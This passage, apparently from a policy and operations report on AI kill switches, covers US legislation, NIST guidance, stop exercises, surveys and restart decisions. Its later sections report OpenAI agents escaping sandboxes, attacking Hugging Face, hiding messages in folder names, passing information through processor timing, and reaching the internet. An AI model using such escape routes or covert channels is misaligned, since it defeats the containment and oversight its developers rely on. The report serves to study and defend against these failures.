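Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. The higher penalty is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest covered company, which earns $500 million a year. For a hypothetical company earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, which the company could afford for a while. The department can also ask the attorney general to go to court. Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault might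 pay nothing.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be in the leadership of a Democratic majority.

### The other bills

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean further delay. The Senate has not voted on the bill.

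Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could halt or limit development at any company whose conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The secretary could act before an incident, whereas the Kill Switch Act's trigger requires one. The power also applies to development, so it might cover a dangerous internal test. But the secretary would have to predict a catastrophe, which is harder to do and easier to dispute than establishing that an incident has happened.

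As introduced, the act would also prevent states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-author.

A third House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for discovering, tracking and controlling agents. As WLRN describes it, the bill would not give anyone the power to stop an agent.

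Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on advanced models but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. President Trump, who can veto a bill, has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

### Guidance and promises

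NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) contains the best-known official advice on stopping AI. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. They should also assign responsibility for doing so and ensure that those responsible understand it. The one-sentence entry sets no time limits, but it does cover who is responsible for stopping the system, the question that caused OpenAI the most trouble.

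Official security advice now covers AI agents. NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a guide to incidents involving them in October 2026, two months after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its advice.

Companies don't have to follow such guidance, but it can gain legal force indirectly. A customer can write it into a contract, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider the official advice at the time. A firm that ignored Manage 2.4 and then couldn't stop its agent could find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

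At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They made no commitment about how fast they would stop a model already in use, although some press reports called the agreement a kill switch. No outside body could enforce the agreement.

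### Revoking an agent's legal authority

Cancelling an agent's credentials ends its technical access, but the firm may still be bound by what the agent does or has done. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under, whether anyone validly granted that authority, or who is responsible for the result.

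Under the law on human agents, if a firm dismisses its buyer, outsiders who reasonably believe he still works there can often hold the firm to the orders he places until they learn otherwise. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and courts haven't settled how far these rules apply to AI agents. But a Canadian tribunal has rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so a firm would be unwise to rely on a similar defence.

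Suppose a firm revokes its purchasing agent at noon, but an order the agent had already queued reaches a supplier at 12:30, and the supplier ships the goods. The firm may have to pay for them even though its records show the agent as disabled. It would be in a stronger position if it had told its suppliers at noon. A revocation procedure should therefore include a list of the outside parties who deal with the agent and a record of when each received notice.

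*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company, with terms that software checks when the agent acts. A supplier could then look up the agent's authority before accepting an order. The scheme would work only with parties who joined it, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

### The dispute over state-ordered shutdown

Supporters of a state power to stop AI systems argue mainly that a government is independent because, unlike the company, it loses no revenue when a system stops. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the power as a remedy for systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Even Anthropic accepted in June that the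 government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it used a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Speed is a weaker argument for giving the state this power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against intrusions. The evidence from July supports him. OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, so no official could have known which company to order to shut them down. Although a state power can shorten the decision when a company knows about the danger and refuses to act, it can't shorten detection, which was the longest stage in several of the incidents described earlier.

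Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and do no more, instead of competing to be safer. This worry is reasonable for detailed technical rules but less convincing for the ability to stop a running system, because the largest developers' published frameworks contain no rule on stopping one that a government minimum could weaken.

His other objection, that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to solve problems with it, deserves more weight. In June the government disclosed no specific finding about national security, and customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days. The Kill Switch Act offers more protection than Anthropic had. The department must report to Congress on each order, and the company can challenge the order before a federal appeals court. But the company must first appeal to the department that issued the order. It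 has 48 hours to petition, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't reply within five days, the petition fails. A mistaken order could therefore keep a system off for a week before a court reviews the order, costing even the smallest covered company about $10 million in revenue.

Keeping the system off during the appeal is defensible, for the same reason that a company should often pause a system before investigating it. But the bill sets no end date for an order, which is harder to defend. An order lasts until the department lifts it or a court overturns it, and the bill doesn't say what a company must show to restart. Under American federal court rules, an emergency order issued without hearing the other side expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. A similar limit here would require the department to justify a long shutdown, rather than leaving the company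 to challenge it.

The bill also requires the department to weigh only one of the two harms when it issues an order. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers the harm of leaving the system on. The department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the bill doesn't require it to do so again for each order. Paul's question about prescriptions is relevant because, although the thresholds exclude most medical software, a hospital may use a product built on a model that the department switches off.

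Officials could also abuse the power selectively. Companies must maintain the ability to suspend accounts, users or patterns of use that the secretary identifies as risking a breach of the law or of the company's terms of service. The department could order this only after a covered incident, and the measure would have to be proportionate. Still, a system built to cut off whomever an official names would be tempting for a government to abuse. Kennedy's version avoids this problem by leaving the switch with the company, but that brings back the conflict of interest that supporters of a state power want to remove.

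Neither version can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the Kill Switch Act as written would not affect such models, and Lieu calls them "a difficult problem". The act would apply to companies that can mostly stop their models already, but not to downloaded copies, which nobody can stop centrally. If customers came to see hosted models as unreliable because an official might switch them off, some would have a reason to move to downloaded ones. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the attack on his company by calling for every defender to have broad access to AI. Broad access would suit his company, whose business is sharing models, but its security team did stop the agents while their developer was unaware of them.

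Perez would extend the power to order a stop so that it covers infrastructure, including the data centres where many downloaded models run. He would also require a stop mechanism to be maintained at every point where someone can halt an agent, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence required to justify a stop. An order to a cloud company could stop a model whose developer has lost control of it, but it could also interrupt other customers on the same machines, and the cloud company would usually know less than anyone else about what the model was doing.

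## Testing a stop and deciding when to restart

Even when the law requires a company to have a way of stopping its AI systems, only a test can show whether it works. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot. The run "did not stop automatically as expected", OpenAI said, as quoted by NDTV, and staff became confused about whether to stop it. They may have taken the missing automatic stop as a sign that the alarm wasn't serious. A rehearsal could have revealed both the fault and the confusion.

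### A timed exercise

A company can test a stop by running a timed exercise on a live copy of the system. The copy uses the same kinds of credentials, monitors and stop controls as the original, but its tools act on dummy accounts, so an action the stop fails to block does no damage. The organiser makes the copy do something forbidden, and the staff on duty respond as they would to a real alarm.

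Staff should know that exercises happen but not when. Nights and weekends are best because people are hardest to reach then. The copy used in the exercise should also include active sub-agents and jobs queued with other services, since a stop that halts a single idle agent may still miss both. The dummy accounts should record the time of each action, so that the result doesn't depend on what the operator's screen shows.

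In the following invented exercise, a purchasing agent and its 19 sub-agents each place one forbidden order a minute. Ten harmless agents do ordinary work alongside them.

| Sunday | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The 20 agents start placing forbidden orders |
| 02:04 | A monitor raises the alarm |
| 02:07 | The engineer on call opens it |
| 02:10 | She orders a stop |
| 02:11 | Her screen shows the purchasing agent as stopped; 17 of the 20 agents have really stopped, and so have 2 of the harmless ones |
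| 03:10 | The last 3 sub-agents stop when their tokens expire |
| 03:25 | The dummy supplier receives the last of 8 orders that the agents had queued with a scheduling service |
| 04:55 | The 2 harmless agents are working again |

The company can calculate everything it needs from this log.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection | 4 min |
| Decision | 6 min |
| Enforcement | 60 min |
| In-flight actions | 15 min |
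| Forbidden orders completed after the stop order | 205 |
| Agents reached within a minute | 17 of 20 |
| False stops | 2 of 10 harmless agents |
| Time to restore service to those two | 2 h 44 min |

Enforcement is the weak stage. The engineer decided quickly, but a company that relied on her screen would record a time to stop of 11 minutes when the actual time was 85 minutes. Three sub-agents held tokens that no service rechecked, and they placed 180 of the 205 late orders.

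If the company revokes the sub-agents' tokens together with the main agent's, the late orders fall from 205 to 28, but the time to stop stays at 85 minutes because the last queued order still arrives at 03:25. Someone would need both figures to see that the repair helped but did not clear the queue. Cancelling the queued orders as well would cut the time to 11 minutes.

The two harmless agents stopped because they shared an account with the purchasing agent. The company would have missed this if it had run the exercise without harmless agents. One night is too short to show how often the monitor raises false alarms, so the company has to measure that over weeks of ordinary work.

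If a stop fails one time in ten, a company would have to test it 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Waking the engineers for that many tests is impractical, but software can repeat the mechanical part, from the stop order to the last action, every night. The company can then run the full exercise a few times a year and vary it, for example by having the decision-maker not answer or by taking the permission service offline.

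The share of agents reached is accurate only if the list of agents is complete. If another team has started five agents that nobody recorded, an exercise can show 20 out of 20 agents reached when 25 are running. The company therefore also has to search for unlisted agents. According to The Insider, OpenAI searches for models running outside Control Room.

### How many organisations are ready

Surveys from 2026 suggest that few organisations could pass such an exercise, though the questions are imprecise and some of the survey firms sell security products. Kiteworks, one such firm, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals for a report published in July. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

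That wording sets several conditions at once. The 79 per cent includes any organisation with a good switch that it has never tested, and might include one whose switch takes ten minutes, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations have no means of stopping an agent. ITPro also describes the gap as widening, but only because the figure exceeded Kiteworks' forecast of 60 per cent. Showing a trend would require asking the same question in two different years. If the 459 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, so the larger doubts are about who chose to answer and what Kiteworks stands to gain.

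The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published two surveys in the spring. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop*, an article about AI in human resources, reports the surveys' results but not their sample sizes or sponsors.

| Survey | Finding | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| April | Had unknown AI agents running | 82 per cent |
| April | Had an incident involving an agent in the past 12 months | 65 per cent |
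| April | Have a formal process for retiring agents | 21 per cent |
| April | Automatically block an action outside an agent's scope | 11 per cent |
| April | Require human approval for such an action | 38 per cent |
| April | Require logging of such an action | 24 per cent |
| March | Can't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's | 68 per cent |

The 11 per cent, which the article treats as the most important number for a kill switch, may be too pessimistic. If an agent has to wait for approval before it acts, the 38 per cent are also protected, at least when the approver pays attention. They aren't protected if approval comes afterwards, and it isn't clear from the summary which is the case.

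The 21 per cent figure is for retiring agents, which is seldom urgent. But staff need a list of an agent's accounts, keys and scheduled jobs to retire it properly, and they need the same list in an emergency. A company without one will have to make it then, while the agent is still running.

All these figures are people's reports about their own organisations, and none comes from observing a stop. Researchers would learn more by asking respondents when they held their last exercise and how many agents it missed.

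### Working without the system

An organisation that can't work without a system will hesitate to stop it. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* describes an agent that suggests corrections to employees' pay. A union rule has changed retroactively, and the agent mistakes the resulting pay changes for errors. A specialist notices six minutes before the payroll run closes. She needs to stop the agent without holding up everyone's wages, which she can do only if people can still finish the run without it.

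A *fallback* (another way of doing the work) can greatly reduce how sure an operator must be of a compromise before shutting a system down. In the earlier example of a service on which lives depend, the operator had to be 91 per cent sure. If a manual process reduces the harm of an outage from ten times the harm of a compromise to 0.4 times, the threshold falls to 29 per cent, so the operator can act on much weaker evidence without better monitoring.

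Two security company executives give ITPro similar advice on preparing a fallback. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends listing the critical processes that use AI models, along with their providers and the data and systems connected to them. Gary Barlet of Illumio recommends avoiding unnecessary dependence on any one provider. Guccione expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

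A second provider helps when a developer or a government withdraws a model, but much less when someone has planted instructions in the company's documents, because the replacement will read the same documents. Two products from different vendors may also run on the same model, so the company has to find out which model each one uses.

Manual fallbacks deteriorate as staff leave or forget the old procedure. A company could have one department run its payroll by hand every quarter, and switch to the fallback during each stop exercise to time the changeover. A working fallback also reduces the pressure to restart a system before anyone knows what went wrong.

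### Why a restart suits a committee

The reasons for letting one person stop a system quickly don't apply to restarting it. While the system is off, it can't do more harm or alter the evidence. A long discussion only prolongs the outage, so specialists have time to read the logs and work through disagreements. If they wrongly approve a restart, the same harm can begin again.

A restart committee can work slowly, but it still needs a limit on how long it investigates. Suppose an idle system costs $2,000 an hour and a second compromise would cost $50,000 an hour for 2 hours and 45 minutes, or $137,500. Ten more hours of investigation would cost $20,000. If they reduced the chance that the fault is still there from 30 to 5 per cent, they would prevent an expected $34,400 of harm, which is more than they cost. If another ten hours would reduce the chance only from 5 to 2 per cent, they would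 prevent about $4,100, and the committee should stop investigating.

Requiring a unanimous vote works well for restarting a system, though it is dangerous for stopping one. If all three reviewers from the earlier voting example must approve a restart, they restart a system that is still compromised only 0.1 per cent of the time. They keep a repaired system off 27.1 per cent of the time, but that mistake means some lost service until the next review.

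### What to establish first

Before approving a restart, the committee should know why the system misbehaved and how it got past its safeguards. Engineers should replace every credential the system could have read, including those it apparently never used. They should copy the logs before making any repairs, because a repair can destroy the record of what happened.

The company then has to reverse the system's effects, or record those it can't reverse. Effects can spread quickly. For example, OpenAI's long-running internal model posted results on GitHub that described a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. The harm was slight, but a leaked password would have spread just as easily. In human resources, a manager who has read a mistaken assessment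 of an employee may still believe it after someone deletes the file. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* therefore recommends recording who saw an agent's output and what they did with it.

The fix also needs testing. OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model after the replay tests described earlier, but the company notes that the model may not repeat the misconduct in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without incident may mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never tried anything. Testers can tell which by running each situation many times, with and without the new safeguards.

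Finally, a named person should approve the restart and record the reasons. That person shouldn't be the head of the paused project.

### The restart of 7 July

OpenAI's hacking tests resumed on 7 July 2026, two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over a shared software service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that the company had met some of these conditions but not the most important one.

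| Condition | State of the case on 7 July |
|---|---|
| Cause found | Only in part: responders knew how the agents had taken over the service, but their leaders did not understand the agents' communication |
| Credentials replaced | Largely: OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and removed a shared one from new jobs |
| Effects reversed or recorded | Largely for the service, whose storage OpenAI preserved; not for the model |
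| Fix tested | OpenAI describes no test against the same agents |
| Named person approves | OpenAI names nobody |

OpenAI also restricted the kinds of request that agents could send and told the service's maker about the flaw. The repairs were sensible for an ordinary break-in, but rebuilding the service could not remove what the model had learned in training. The agents soon got back online through a different, previously unknown weakness and rebuilt their message board by writing messages into folder names.

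A search for the cause might have found what the later investigation did. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI could have resumed with only the other 700 tasks, which would have removed much of the agents' reason to look for help outside. Nobody had done this analysis in July, which is an argument for keeping the tests off until someone had.

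### OpenAI's longer pauses

OpenAI was more cautious after it learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed the halted research jobs individually and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then resumed training on a smaller scale and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence about the models' behaviour. Starting with smaller runs limits the damage if the fix fails, though they may not reveal behaviour that appears only in a large one.

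OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company introduced new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experiments remained paused. OpenAI had also based a test on the July incident. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried.

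The result is encouraging, but it supports the restart only indirectly. The restarted run was for a future version of Astra, and further training can change a model's behaviour. The agents in July had also reasoned at length about how the test would score them, so a capable model might recognise a planted target. Just over three weeks after the restart, a research model reached the outside chatbot. OpenAI's accounts don't connect that model with the large run, but the new requirements had evidently not closed every route to the internet.

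OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every one of the few connections OpenAI had kept after July for logging, authentication and similar purposes. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in a processor's timing, with no network connection between them.

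OpenAI patched what it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also changed what the models could access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an offline environment where models can practise browsing stored copies of web pages. This fallback for live access makes a restart easier to justify, because the company no longer has to show that a model would behave well on the internet.

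The October restart came closer to meeting the conditions than the one in July, because attackers had tested the fixes. But OpenAI concluded only that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing" their activity. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that would trigger an alarm but are safe only if someone acts on it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI announced Control Room more than five weeks after the restart, so it is unclear how much of its new stop mechanism was working when training resumed.

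### Safety cases

The argument for a restart can be a safety case, like those OpenAI requires for agents' jobs in Control Room. A safety case consists of a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, the reasons for believing the claim, and evidence for each reason.

For a run about to resume, the claim might be that the model can't do serious harm outside its sandbox. The reasons might be that it has no route to the internet, that a monitor would notice if it looked for one, and that staff could stop the run before it succeeded. The evidence would include the results of simulated attacks, the monitor's record on past incidents and the log of the latest stop exercise. If that log showed that three of twenty agents kept running for an hour, the argument about stopping in time would fail, and the committee would have to refuse the restart or rely on something else.

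Writing the argument down also makes it easier to see when it no longer holds. For example, a safety case that assumes no internet access fails once a researcher adds a tool that needs it. Each job's identifier in Control Room leads to its safety case, so when a new weakness is discovered, a company with such a system could find every job whose case depends on the broken protection and stop only those.

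A safety case can still persuade people of something false. Before July, a safety case for the hacking tests could have cited a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated, but the agents escaped from it through flaws nobody knew about. The people who write a safety case also usually want the run to go ahead. A committee should ask someone outside the project to find the argument most likely to be wrong, then decide whether the remaining protections would be enough if that argument failed.
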